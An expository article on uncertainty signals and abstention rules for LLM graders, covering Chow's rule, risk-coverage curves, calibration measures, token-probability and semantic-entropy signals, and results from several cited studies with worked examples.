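# Uncertainty signals for abstention and for flagging unreliable LLM graders

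## What it means for an automated grader to abstain

Developers prompt large language models (LLMs) to score another model's answers, pick the better of two answers or mark exams, mostly because human graders are slow and expensive. An LLM grader, called an "LLM judge" in much of the literature, is a language model prompted or trained to judge an output. Its decision on one item is called its verdict.

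A grader that always returns a verdict will sometimes be wrong, and its errors carry over into whatever uses the verdicts, such as a leaderboard, a training reward or a student's grade. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), which proposes a method for graders that check facts, describes a remedy called selective evaluation, in which the grader returns a verdict only when that verdict is likely to be correct and otherwise abstains. This requires an uncertainty signal, which is a number that tends to rise with the chance of error, and a threshold that separates the verdicts to accept from those to withhold or hand to a person. If the signal is reversed so that it rises with the chance of being correct, it is called a confidence.

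### Grading formats and what counts as an error

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives prompt templates for the common grading formats. In pointwise scoring, the grader reads one response and gives it an absolute score, such as an integer from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. In pairwise comparison, it reads two responses and picks the better one. Either prompt can also include a reference answer to check against, which helps on factual questions where the model's own knowledge is unreliable, or a rubric that lists the criteria. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) adds each of these in turn to a plain pairwise prompt. A grader with a rubric may also mark each criterion yes or no, or award points for it, as in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), where the questions have official point values.

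A grader's yes/no verdict is wrong if it differs from the label a person gives, or from the majority label if several people label the item. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether AI agents hold back from actions they should not take, used an LLM grader to mark whether each agent's response was an abstention. Three annotators then labelled 200 of the responses. The grader disagreed with their majority on 4, an error rate of 2%, and each time it marked an abstention where most annotators saw none. The annotators were unanimous on 91.5% of the responses, so by the same standard one of the three was wrong on each of the other 17.

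In a pairwise comparison, a grader is wrong when it chooses the answer that people like less. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* cites over 80% agreement between GPT-4's verdicts and human preferences in MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, two early collections of such comparisons. Ties and malformed outputs need a separate scoring rule. *Graph-Structured Rubrics* (2026) reports the share of pairs on which the grader chose A or B, the accuracy on those pairs, and an overall accuracy that counts ties and invalid outputs as errors. The overall accuracy is the product of the other two figures, so a grader that decides 90% of pairs and gets 80% of those right scores 72%.

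Errors are harder to define when scores are numerical. If a person gives an essay 8 and the grader gives it 7, someone has to decide whether that counts as an error before an error rate can be calculated. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) includes this choice in its definitions as a tolerance, usually zero for labels and greater than zero for quantities. The choice matters when graders award partial credit. In *RealMath-Eval* (2026), graders score a student's solution against a reference answer and a rubric, which requires them to judge logical validity and notice missing intermediate steps. A one-point difference on this task may reflect a real grading mistake.

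Human verdicts aren't always fixed either. *SoK* (2026), a review of legal grading, describes a Thai bar-exam study in which three examiners disagreed about answers that the grading regulation didn't cover. Of 26 LLM graders, 22 scored in or near the majority reading, and none reproduced the minority reading, which was also defensible. In another study it reviews, attorneys recovered the order of answers of known quality almost perfectly when they compared pairs, but barely at all when they scored against a rubric. So changing the format can make human labels less reliable, even with no model involved. The literature calls spread due to real disagreement among raters aleatoric, and spread due to the grader's ignorance of what the raters would say epistemic. A grader's error rate is always measured against a particular set of human labels, and everything below takes that set as given.

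### A predictor and an acceptance rule

Researchers studied machines that decline to answer long before language models existed, under the names reject option, selective classification and selective prediction. These systems combine a predictor, which here is the grader, with an acceptance rule that determines whether to accept each prediction.

Hendrickx and colleagues sort systems that can abstain by how the abstention rule connects to the predictor. A separated rule filters items before the predictor runs, using only the item itself, which suits items unlike anything in the training data. A dependent rule uses the predictor's output, usually through a confidence score. An integrated system treats abstention as one more possible output. All three are possible with an LLM grader, and the integrated kind needs one extra line in the prompt. For example, *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), a benchmark for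 graders of combined text and images, let the grader return "N/A" when it could not properly evaluate a response. GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-VL did so on nearly half of the items in one category of deliberately altered inputs, while LLaVA-Critic seldom used the option.

An "N/A" option lets the grader decide when to abstain and gives its operator no threshold to adjust. The grader may also not use the option reliably. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) notes that medical LLMs often fail to abstain under clinical uncertainty, and calls it unclear whether an automated grader can do better. With a dependent rule that has a threshold, the operator can make abstention stricter or more lenient on the same verdicts, so most of the theory concerns such rules.

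(One possible confusion: some graders have "abstention" among their labels without ever abstaining. In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) the grader returns A, B or C for a correct answer, an incorrect one or an abstention. C describes the answer under examination and has nothing to do with the grader's own doubt.)

Write $f(x)$ for the verdict on item $x$, and let $g(x)$ be 1 if the rule accepts that verdict and 0 if it does not. Let $\ell$ be 1 for a wrong verdict and 0 for a right one. Two numbers then describe the system. Coverage is the share of items whose verdict the rule accepts, and selective risk is the error rate among those:

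$$\phi = \mathbb{E}[g(X)], \qquad R = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X),Y)\,g(X)]}{\phi}.$$

On a finite test set, coverage is the number of accepted verdicts divided by the number of all verdicts, and selective risk is the fraction of accepted verdicts that are wrong. Dong and Shinnou (2026) point out in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* that, with one answer per query, selective risk equals what statisticians call the marginal false discovery rate, which is why some papers use that name.

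Neither number means much alone. A rule that accepts one very safe verdict and rejects a thousand others has a selective risk near zero but is of little use. The two are therefore usually plotted together as a risk–coverage curve, which shows selective risk against coverage as the threshold moves from strict to lax. The table below lists ten invented verdicts from most to least confident. Its last two columns give the coverage and selective risk from accepting every verdict down to that row.

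| Verdict | Confidence | Correct? | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | yes | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.97 | yes | 20% | 0% |
| 3 | 0.96 | no | 30% | 33% |
| 4 | 0.93 | yes | 40% | 25% |
| 5 | 0.90 | yes | 50% | 20% |
| 6 | 0.86 | yes | 60% | 17% |
| 7 | 0.82 | yes | 70% | 14% |
| 8 | 0.74 | no | 80% | 25% |
| 9 | 0.68 | yes | 90% | 22% |
| 10 | 0.65 | no | 100% | 30% |

The right-hand end of the curve is the grader's ordinary error rate, 30%, which is the same for any confidence signal. The rest of the curve depends on how well the signal separates right verdicts from wrong ones. A perfect signal would put the three errors at the bottom of the table and keep the risk at zero up to 70% coverage, while a useless one would leave the risk around 30% throughout. The actual curve jumps at verdict 3, an error with a confidence of 0.96. That error counts in every row below it,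 so the risk is at least 14% for any threshold that accepts more than two verdicts.

The area under the curve summarizes it in one number. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, interpret this area as the expected selective risk when the target coverage is chosen uniformly at random. Averaging the last column of the table gives about 0.19, compared with 0.30 for random order and about 0.06 for perfect order. More recently, *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* used the area to compare answering methods, but only those with an adjustable threshold. A model trained to abstain by itself gives a single point rather than a curve, so it has to be compared with other methods at matched coverage.

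### Chow's rule

The costs of errors and reviews determine how strict the threshold should be. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the verdict on item $x$ is wrong, $c_e$ the cost of accepting a wrong verdict, and $c_r$ the cost of having a person review the item. Assume for now that correct verdicts cost nothing and the reviewer never errs.

Accepting the verdict on $x$ costs $p(x)\,c_e$ on average, and sending it to review costs $c_r$ for certain. The total bill is a sum over items, and a decision on one item does not affect the price of any other, so the cheapest policy is to take the cheaper action each time. Accept when $p(x)\,c_e \le c_r$, which is to say when

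$$p(x) \le \frac{c_r}{c_e}.$$

This is Chow's rule. If a review costs 2 dollars and a wrong grade costs 20, the threshold is 2/20 = 0.10. Accepting a verdict with a 4% chance of error costs 80 cents on average, so it stands. Accepting one with a 25% chance of error costs 5 dollars on average, so it goes to the reviewer.

If reviewers get 5% of items wrong, the expected cost of a review is 2 + 0.05 × 20 = 3 dollars, and the threshold for abstaining rises to 0.15. If a review costs at least half as much as an error, a grader choosing between two labels should never abstain, because the more likely label has at most a 50% chance of being wrong.

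The rule comes from work on character recognition. Chow (1957), in *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions*, treated recognition with rejection as a problem in decision theory. Highleyman (1962), crediting the general solution to Chow, gave the version with one penalty for errors, a smaller one for rejections and none for correct readings. Chow's later paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), described the optimum rejection rule and a general relation between the error and reject probabilities. The argument has changed little since then. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) states the rule as a theorem for general losses and derives it the same way, by minimising the objective one input at a time.

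Chow assumed complete knowledge of the probabilities, including $p(x)$, which nobody has for an LLM grader. In *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) studied what a system can achieve with only a finite training sample, and made the trade-off between risk and coverage central to the subject. They describe a strategy that never errs: accept a prediction only if every hypothesis still consistent with the training data agrees on it. If the set of hypotheses is finite and one of them is true, the strategy rejects a smaller share of items as the sample grows. With an infinite set, there may be no guarantee of any coverage, and for linear classifiers they give a distribution that forces any zero-error learner to reject everything. An operator who demands almost no errors should therefore expect to review many items.

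Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, applied the idea to neural networks. They used a trained image classifier's highest class probability as its confidence and looked for a threshold that would meet a chosen error rate. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, a target of 1% error left 79% of the test images covered, with a measured error of 0.92%. They also tried a second confidence signal, the variation in the network's output when parts of it drop out at random. On the larger ImageNet set, at 60% coverage, the choice of signal alone raised the error rate from 10% with the first to more than 20% with the second.

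Their approach also avoids numerical penalties, which are often hard to set; Geifman and El-Yaniv's example is the penalty for wrongly disengaging an autopilot. An operator can instead set a maximum selective risk and accept as many verdicts as possible, or set a minimum coverage and make the risk as low as possible. The second option suits a team with limited time for review. If it has 1,000 verdicts and can review 200, coverage must be at least 0.8. Franc and colleagues proved that the optimal policies in all these cases differ only in where they place a cut-off on the probability of error. Each policy accepts verdicts below the cut-off, rejects those above it, and may have to choose at random, with a set probability, for those exactly on it.

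### Calibration and ranking

Chow's rule compares the probability that a verdict is wrong with 0.10. If we estimate that probability from the grader's confidence, we accept every verdict with a confidence of 0.90 or more, which in the table above means verdicts 1 to 5. One of them is wrong, so the total cost is 30 dollars, with 20 for the error and 10 for reviewing the other five verdicts. Reviewing all ten, with no automatic grading, would have cost 20 dollars.

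The confidences in the table are too high. They average 0.85, and 70% of the verdicts are right. A grader is calibrated when its stated probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that of all verdicts with confidence 0.8, 80% are right. Expected calibration error measures the departure from this. It sorts the verdicts into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

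$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\bigr|.$$

With two bins of five, the upper half of the table has average confidence 0.95 and accuracy 0.80, and the lower half has 0.75 and 0.60. Both gaps are 0.15, so the calibration error is 0.15. This error depends on the binning, so five bins of two give 0.21 on the same data.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence $c_i$ and the outcome $z_i$, which is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one:

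$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (c_i - z_i)^2.$$

It comes to 0.206 for the table. Verdict 3 alone contributes 0.092 of that, because squaring gives a confident error a lot of weight. Lower is better for both measures.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, depends only on the order of the confidence values. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The table has seven right verdicts and three wrong ones, so there are 21 right-wrong pairs. Of the wrong verdicts, verdict 3 has lower confidence than two of the right ones, verdict 8 lower than six, and verdict 10 lower than all seven. So 15 of the 21 pairs are in the correct order, and the AUROC is 0.71, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Five of the six misordered pairs involve verdict 3.

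Now subtract 0.15 from every confidence. In both halves of the table average confidence now equals accuracy, and the two-bin calibration error falls from 0.15 to zero. The Brier score improves to 0.184. The AUROC is still 0.71, because subtracting a constant reorders nothing, and every entry in the coverage and selective-risk columns stays where it was. The same holds for any strictly increasing rescaling $h$: the verdicts with $c \ge t$ are exactly the verdicts with $h(c) \ge h(t)$, so each point on the old curve is a point on the new one under a different threshold. (Rounding is not strictly increasing. It creates ties, and those can change the curve.)

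The subtraction does change the effect of a threshold at 0.90. The highest confidence is now 0.84, so Chow's rule sends all ten verdicts to review and the cost drops from 30 dollars to 20. With hindsight, accepting the top two and reviewing the rest would have cost only 16 dollars, but ten verdicts are far too few to learn that from. Zero error in two bins also proves little, because with five bins the adjusted confidences still show an error of 0.18.

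A grader can also be calibrated without ranking its verdicts by reliability. Suppose it attached a confidence of 0.70, equal to its accuracy, to every verdict. Its calibration error would be zero and its Brier score 0.21, barely worse than the 0.206 of the original confidences, yet its AUROC would be 0.5 and no threshold could separate correct verdicts from incorrect ones. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder form of this problem in models that predict whether they can solve a problem themselves or should delegate it. One trained model chose to solve 82.4% of a set of mathematics problems and could actually solve 81.8%, but only 79.0% of its individual decisions were right. A model trained differently got 87.8% of its decisions right. These models were not grading answers, but the same weakness could go unnoticed in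 a grader whose average confidence equals its accuracy.

An acceptance gate therefore needs good ranking above all. Geifman and El-Yaniv said that the network outputs they used, which other authors had criticised as poor probabilities, only had to provide a coherent order for choosing what to reject. Franc and colleagues showed that any score which preserves the order of the true error probabilities is sufficient to build the optimal rule. Even Chow's rule does not require full calibration. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) notes that with a rejection cost of 0.2, it is enough to know that a label's probability exceeds 0.8, so the decision is the same whether the true value is 0.88 or 0.96.

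If someone reads the threshold as a probability, as in the 0.90 gate above, the confidence scores must be calibrated near that threshold. Otherwise, the scores can serve only to rank verdicts, with the cut-off chosen using items that people have already labelled. Dong and Shinnou use this approach to turn an arbitrary uncertainty score into a rule with a statistical guarantee on selective risk. A score of 0.90 then does not have to mean 90%, but the approach cannot correct a signal that ranks wrong verdicts as the most confident.

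## Uncertainty read from token probabilities

A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and outputs one of them. Uncertainty signals built from these probabilities need no extra training and often no extra computation. Most research on these signals concerns models that answer questions in free text. A grader outputs a short label, which avoids some of the difficulties of free text but not others.

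### From one token to a whole answer

The probability of an answer $y$ with $T$ tokens, given a prompt $x$, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, the sequence log-probability:

$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

This measure gives longer answers lower scores, even when the probability of each token is the same. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a three-token answer has a probability of 0.73 and a ten-token answer has a probability of 0.35. Length normalisation divides the sum of the log-probabilities by the number of tokens, $T$. Both answers then have a mean log-probability of −0.105, which corresponds to a probability of 0.9 per token.

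Averaging can hide a low probability on the one token that matters. Suppose a model writes "The capital of Australia is Sydney", with a probability of 0.99 for each of the first five words and 0.50 for the city. If each word is one token, the geometric mean is 0.88, which looks fairly safe. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* averages only over the tokens of the final answer, which its prompt tells the model to put in a box. The earlier tokens still influence the probabilities of the answer tokens.

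Sequence log-probability and its average describe the one answer that the model wrote. Predictive entropy describes the spread over all the answers it could have written:

$$H(Y \mid x) = -\sum_{y} p(y \mid x)\,\log p(y \mid x).$$

Entropy is zero if the model always writes the same answer, and it grows as the probability spreads across different answers. Computing it exactly would require summing over every possible string, which is infeasible, so in practice one samples some answers and averages their negative log-probabilities.

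The next table gives an invented model's answers to two questions, with the same four probabilities for each.

| Probability | "What is the capital of Australia?" | "Where was this painter born?" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | Canberra | Lyon |
| 0.30 | It's Canberra | Lille |
| 0.25 | The capital is Canberra | Nantes |
| 0.05 | Sydney | Nice |

The predictive entropy is 1.22 in both columns (with natural logarithms), because the formula uses only the strings' probabilities. But the model gives 95% probability to one answer for the Australian capital, while it spreads its probability over several birthplaces for the painter. The most likely string has a probability of 0.40 in each column, so sequence log-probability doesn't distinguish the two cases either.

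### Semantic entropy

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, proposed to measure the entropy over meanings instead of strings. Their method has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Group the answers that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if each entails the other. "Lyon" entails "somewhere in France" but the reverse does not hold, so those two stay apart.
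3. Add up the probabilities within each group and compute the entropy over the groups.

In the table above, the three Canberra answers merge into one group with a probability of 0.95, which lowers the entropy for the Australian question from 1.22 to 0.20. The entropy for the painter question stays at 1.22.

Farquhar, Kossen, Kuhn and Gal used semantic entropy to detect hallucinations in a 2024 paper in *Nature*. A common simplification replaces the summed probabilities with counts, so it works without access to token probabilities. If seven of ten samples mean Canberra, two Sydney and one Melbourne, the group frequencies are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the entropy is 0.80. This signal is coarse, taking at most 42 values, because ten samples allow only 42 combinations of group sizes. Questions on which all ten samples agree all score zero, so no threshold can separate them from one another.

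*Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) argues that semantic entropy was introduced without proper theoretical grounding, and derives it from the established treatment of uncertainty in classifiers. It classes semantic entropy as aleatoric, which here refers to the spread of answers from a given model, not disagreement among raters. If a model gives the same false answer in every sample, its semantic entropy is zero, so the measure doesn't flag the error.

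### P(True)

Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, used a different approach. The model answers the question, then receives the question and its own answer in a new prompt that asks whether the answer is true. The signal is the probability of the token "True", rescaled so that "True" and "False" add up to one:

$$P(\text{True}) = \frac{p_{\text{True}}}{p_{\text{True}} + p_{\text{False}}}.$$

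If "True" has a probability of 0.60 and "False" 0.15, the result is 0.80. The wording of the answer matters much less here, because the model no longer spreads its probability over paraphrases. This method needs one short extra prompt, while semantic entropy in its usual form needs ten extra answers. In effect the model grades its own answer with a single token, and the same computation works when it grades someone else's.

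### How well the signals work in question answering

*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* compares the three kinds of signal on three open models and three sets of factual questions, with no documents to consult. Within each of the nine model and question-set combinations, every signal was set to withhold nearly the same number of answers. On average, 59% of the answers withheld using mean log-probability were wrong, compared with 75% for P(True) and 85% for semantic entropy.

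The first of these figures is less impressive than it looks. The paper's results imply that Qwen2.5-7B got about 40% of all questions wrong on the trivia dataset TriviaQA, so withholding answers at random would have been right about 40% of the time, compared with 44% using mean log-probability and 87% using semantic entropy. All three models reasoned in writing before they answered, which also affects token probabilities.

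The comparison also included TruthRL, which trains a model to abstain by itself. It gives the model a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. Of the answers TruthRL held back, 84% would have been wrong, about the same as with a threshold on semantic entropy. TruthRL still had fewer errors at the same coverage, because its training had improved the answers. However, its coverage was hard to adjust. In eight of the nine combinations, coverage varied by less than 5 percentage points across three versions trained with different rewards for abstention.

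The paper therefore suggests training a model only for accuracy and using a threshold on a separate signal to decide when it should abstain. With semantic entropy as the signal, the average error rate was 0.2 points lower than TruthRL's at the same coverage, which is practically a tie. With a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations, it was 1.5 points lower, and the probe version had the lower error rate in 17 of 27 comparisons. The probe must be trained on answers already marked right or wrong, whereas semantic entropy needs labels only for setting the threshold.

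Dong and Shinnou used semantic entropy from ten samples to decide which answers to accept from seven models. The results below all use a target of at most 10% errors among accepted answers and the version of their method that generally accepted more answers.

| Model and question set | Error rate without abstention | Error rate among accepted answers | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, CommonsenseQA | 16.8% | 9.2% | 86.5% |
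| Qwen2.5-3B, TriviaQA | 16.3% | 8.6% | 51.7% |
| Vicuna-13B, CommonsenseQA | 34.7% | 7.1% | 13.2% |

The two Qwen models started with nearly the same error rate, yet one could answer 87% of its questions and the other only 52%. Most of that difference must come from how well the entropy ranked right answers above wrong ones. Vicuna-13B could meet the target only by discarding almost all of its answers.

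The error rates in these two papers are not comparable. Dong and Shinnou report that Qwen2.5-7B gets 12.5% of TriviaQA wrong, while the results in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* imply about 40%. Dong and Shinnou count a free-text answer as correct if its sentence-similarity score with the reference reaches 0.6, while the other paper uses an LLM grader to compare the final answer with the reference. The prompts and questions also differ, but a similarity of 0.6 is a lenient standard for a one-word fact, and a gate set to allow 10% errors under that standard might let through far more under a stricter one.

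### Questions with several right answers, or none

The experiments above mostly use questions with one right answer. In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) compared such questions with two other kinds. GPT-5 rewrote existing questions into 539 sets of three, and people checked and corrected the results. Each set had a question with a single correct answer, a version for which any one of several answers is acceptable, and a version missing an essential detail, so that the only proper response is to ask for clarification. Five models answered the questions, and the researchers applied 16 uncertainty methods to the answers.

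They use the prediction–rejection ratio, which measures how the average quality of the remaining answers improves as the least certain ones are removed, up to 75% of the total. The ratio is scaled so that removing answers at random scores 0 and removing them in the best possible order scores 1. The table gives averages over the five models for four of the methods. The last column mixes single-answer questions with ambiguous ones.

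| Signal | One right answer | Several right answers | Ambiguous questions mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 |
| Length-normalised probability | 0.556 | 0.372 | 0.415 |
| Predictive entropy from samples | 0.587 | 0.425 | 0.439 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 |

All 16 methods got worse in both of the harder settings. When a question has several right answers, they get worse because the model splits its probability among those answers. If there are $N$ equally good answers and the model spreads its probability evenly over them, each has a probability of $1/N$ and a negative log-probability of $\log N$. For example, a model asked to name a desert animal might spread its probability evenly over eight good answers. Each then has a probability of 0.125, and the model looks as unsure as one that is guessing. Semantic entropy does not help, because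 "camel" and "scorpion" mean different things.

Ambiguous questions cause the opposite problem. The models almost never asked for clarification. They chose one interpretation and gave an answer with high probability, so the uncertainty scores were lower than for ordinary wrong answers.

In the table, semantic entropy is barely ahead of plain sequence probability, 0.589 to 0.580 in the easiest column. This gap is much smaller than the one between semantic entropy and mean log-probability in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*. Goloburda and colleagues left out reasoning models, and the two papers use different measures, so the exact cause of the difference is unclear. Still, it seems unwise to assume that drawing ten samples will always be worth the extra computation.

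Both problems may also affect graders. If two answers are equally good, either verdict, "A" or "B", is defensible, so an even probability split between them is not a sign of incompetence. If a rubric is vague, the grader may settle on one reading and return a confident verdict. Goloburda and colleagues tested only question answering, so applying their findings to graders is an extrapolation, though I see no reason graders would be unaffected.

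### The verdict token

Most graders avoid the paraphrase problem because their output includes a label from a short fixed list. Reading the probability of that label correctly still takes four steps.

The first step is to find the token that states the verdict. If the prompt prescribes the ending "The result is: [1]", that token is the one after the opening bracket. A program that searches for any "1" might pick up a figure quoted in an explanation. A label can also span several tokens. In "Response 2", the word "Response" is nearly certain whatever the verdict, so only the digit is informative. On a ten-point scale, some models write "10" as "1" followed by "0", so the probability of "1" covers both 1 and 10. Multiplying it by the probability that "0" comes next gives the probability of a 10.

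Next, pool the surface forms. Suppose a yes/no grader has these probabilities at the verdict position:

| Token | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.52 |
| "yes" | 0.20 |
| "YES" | 0.03 |
| "No" | 0.15 |
| "no" | 0.05 |
| everything else | 0.05 |

On its own, a probability of 0.52 for the token "Yes" suggests near-even odds. Pooling the token variants of each answer gives 0.75 for "yes" and 0.20 for "no". Dividing both by their total of 0.95 normalises them to 0.79 and 0.21.

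The last step reduces the distribution to one number. The maximum is the probability of the most likely label, here 0.79. The margin is the difference between the probabilities of the two most likely labels, here 0.58. The entropy is 0.51. With two labels, it doesn't matter which measure is used, because all three depend only on the larger probability and rank the verdicts in the same order of confidence.

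With three labels, the maximum probability, the margin and the entropy can rank verdicts differently. For example, a pairwise grader that can answer A, B or tie might give probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01 for one pair of answers, and 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25 for another. The maximum is 0.50 both times. By the margin between the top two labels, the first verdict is far less certain (0.01 against 0.25). By entropy, it is more certain (0.74 against 1.04), because the grader gives a tie almost no probability. The margin is better for catching verdicts that could easily have gone the other way.

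*An Empirical Analysis of Uncertainty in Large Language Model Evaluations* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the probability of the token that states the result, such as "Tie", as the grader's confidence.

### Scores on a scale

Scores have an order, and the maximum ignores it. Here are two invented distributions over a scale from 1 to 5:

| Essay | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Expected score | Standard deviation |
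|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 3.83 | 0.96 |
| Q | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 3.10 | 1.87 |

The expected score is the sum of each score times its probability. For essay P that is 0.02 × 1 + 0.08 × 2 + 0.20 × 3 + 0.45 × 4 + 0.25 × 5 = 3.83. The variance is the expected squared score minus the square of the expected score, or 15.59 − 14.67 = 0.92. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, 0.96.

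The highest probability is 0.45 for both essays, so by that measure the two verdicts are equally reliable. The standard deviation is almost twice as large for Q, where the probability is split mostly between the highest and lowest scores. Q's expected score of 3.10 is also misleading as a grade, since the grader gives a score of 3 a probability of only 0.05.

If a verdict within one point of the human score counts as correct, the natural measure of confidence is the total probability of all scores within one point of the verdict. This is 0.20 + 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.90 for P, whose verdict is 4, and 0.50 for Q, whose verdict is 5.

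### What can spoil the reading

Some systems force the grader to return a valid label by blocking every other token. Suppose a grader gives "Yes" a probability of 0.06 and "No" 0.02, and puts the rest on tokens that would begin a sentence saying the reference answer is missing. Blocking everything but the two labels turns this into a 75% confident "Yes". Dividing each label's probability by their total has the same effect, so recording that total first is useful. A total of 0.08 is a reason to send the item to a person, whatever the ratio of the two labels.

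The order of the verdict and explanation also affects the verdict's probability. Xie and colleagues' default prompt asks for the verdict first and a brief explanation afterwards, so the probability reflects the grader's immediate judgement. If the explanation comes first, the probability depends on the conclusion the grader has already reached in it.

Some commercial interfaces don't reveal token probabilities. Xie and colleagues excluded Claude from their study for this reason, but Goloburda and colleagues were able to apply token-probability methods to GPT-4.1. Access depends on the provider and the model, so it is worth checking before building a gate on these probabilities. If an interface returns only the few most likely tokens, a missing label is at most as likely as the least likely token listed, and this bound is often tight enough to be useful. If it returns no probabilities, the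 obvious substitute is the share of repeated samples that return each label.

Post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, can distort the probabilities even when they are visible. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) found that the pretrained model's answer probabilities on multiple-choice exam questions closely matched its accuracy, and that post-training weakened the match. This can happen when training makes all the probabilities more extreme. The yes/no grader above has odds of 3.75 to 1 in favour of "yes". If training cubes all such odds, they become about 53 to 1, and the confidence rises from 0.79 to 0.98 with no gain in accuracy. This harms calibration but doesn't change how the verdicts rank by confidence.

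Training can also disturb how these signals rank answers. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) compared models before and after reinforcement learning for accuracy. The training raised accuracy by 2.4 to 5.9 points in every setting. The AUROC of the token and sampling signals mostly changed modestly for the two Qwen models, but often fell substantially for Llama-3.1-8B, especially on two of the three question sets. A probe refitted after the training held up better. These models were answering questions, not grading, but a team that updates its grader would be wise to retest both the signal and the threshold.

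### Nine graders compared

Xie and colleagues measured the confidence of nine graders on 80 questions from MT-Bench and 170 instructions from the test set of PandaLM, a model trained for grading. The graders either scored answers by Llama2-7B from 0 to 9 or compared them with answers by Llama2-13B. Six of the graders were general models, and the other three, PandaLM-7B and two versions of Prometheus 2, had been trained on human assessments. The table shows the average probability of the verdict token.

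| Grader | Scoring, MT-Bench | Scoring, PandaLM | Comparison, MT-Bench | Comparison, PandaLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.417 | 0.473 | 0.699 | 0.809 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.605 | 0.645 | 0.776 | 0.820 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.629 | 0.594 | 0.848 | 0.884 |
| Llama3-70B | 0.644 | 0.548 | 0.791 | 0.849 |
| Llama2-70B | 0.953 | 0.960 | 0.908 | 0.931 |
| Qwen2-72B | 0.675 | 0.692 | 0.762 | 0.806 |
| PandaLM-7B | – | – | 0.596 | 0.704 |
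| Prometheus2-7B | 0.993 | 0.991 | 0.990 | 0.993 |
| Prometheus2-8x7B | 0.870 | 0.887 | 0.967 | 0.974 |

Confidence did not rise with size or general ability. GPT-4o was less confident than GPT-4o-mini in every column, and the larger Prometheus was less confident than the smaller one. Llama2-70B and Llama3-70B are the same size, but their scoring confidence on MT-Bench differed by 0.31. Training on human assessments also had no uniform effect. PandaLM-7B had the lowest confidence in comparisons and Prometheus2-7B had the highest. The Prometheus models write an explanation before giving a verdict, while PandaLM writes one afterwards.

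The six general models' confidence on MT-Bench averaged 0.654 when scoring and 0.797 when comparing. Xie and colleagues suggest that a grader is less sure how to score an answer with nothing to compare it to. Part of the gap could also arise because the scoring task has ten labels and the comparison task has three. A grader that splits its probability between a 6 and a 7 has a low maximum probability even if either score would do. This also makes GPT-4o's 0.417 hard to interpret. Xie and colleagues treat it as a sign of instability, but it could equally reflect how arbitrary the choice between neighbouring scores is.

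They also attribute Llama2-70B's high confidence to grading a model from its own family, whose style they suspect is more familiar because of shared training data. Llama2-70B gave Llama2-7B an average score of 7.9, while the six general graders together averaged 6.5. But all the answers in this comparison came from Llama 2 models, so a grader that is overconfident about everything would have produced the same confidence figures. Only a test on other families' answers under the same prompt could distinguish between the two explanations.

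These averages don't measure accuracy, so Xie and colleagues built a test set of 220 human-labeled comparisons about the 2024 Olympics. This time the general graders wrote an explanation before the verdict, and their average confidence was between 0.968 and 0.986. Accuracy rose with confidence. It ranged from 27% (Llama2-70B) to 63% (GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini) for verdicts with a confidence between 0.6 and 0.8, and from 58% to 72% for those above 0.8.

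The signal had some value for ranking, but a gate at 0.8 would have helped little. GPT-4o's average was 0.968, so at most 16% of its verdicts can have been below 0.8. Of the verdicts above 0.8, 32% were wrong.

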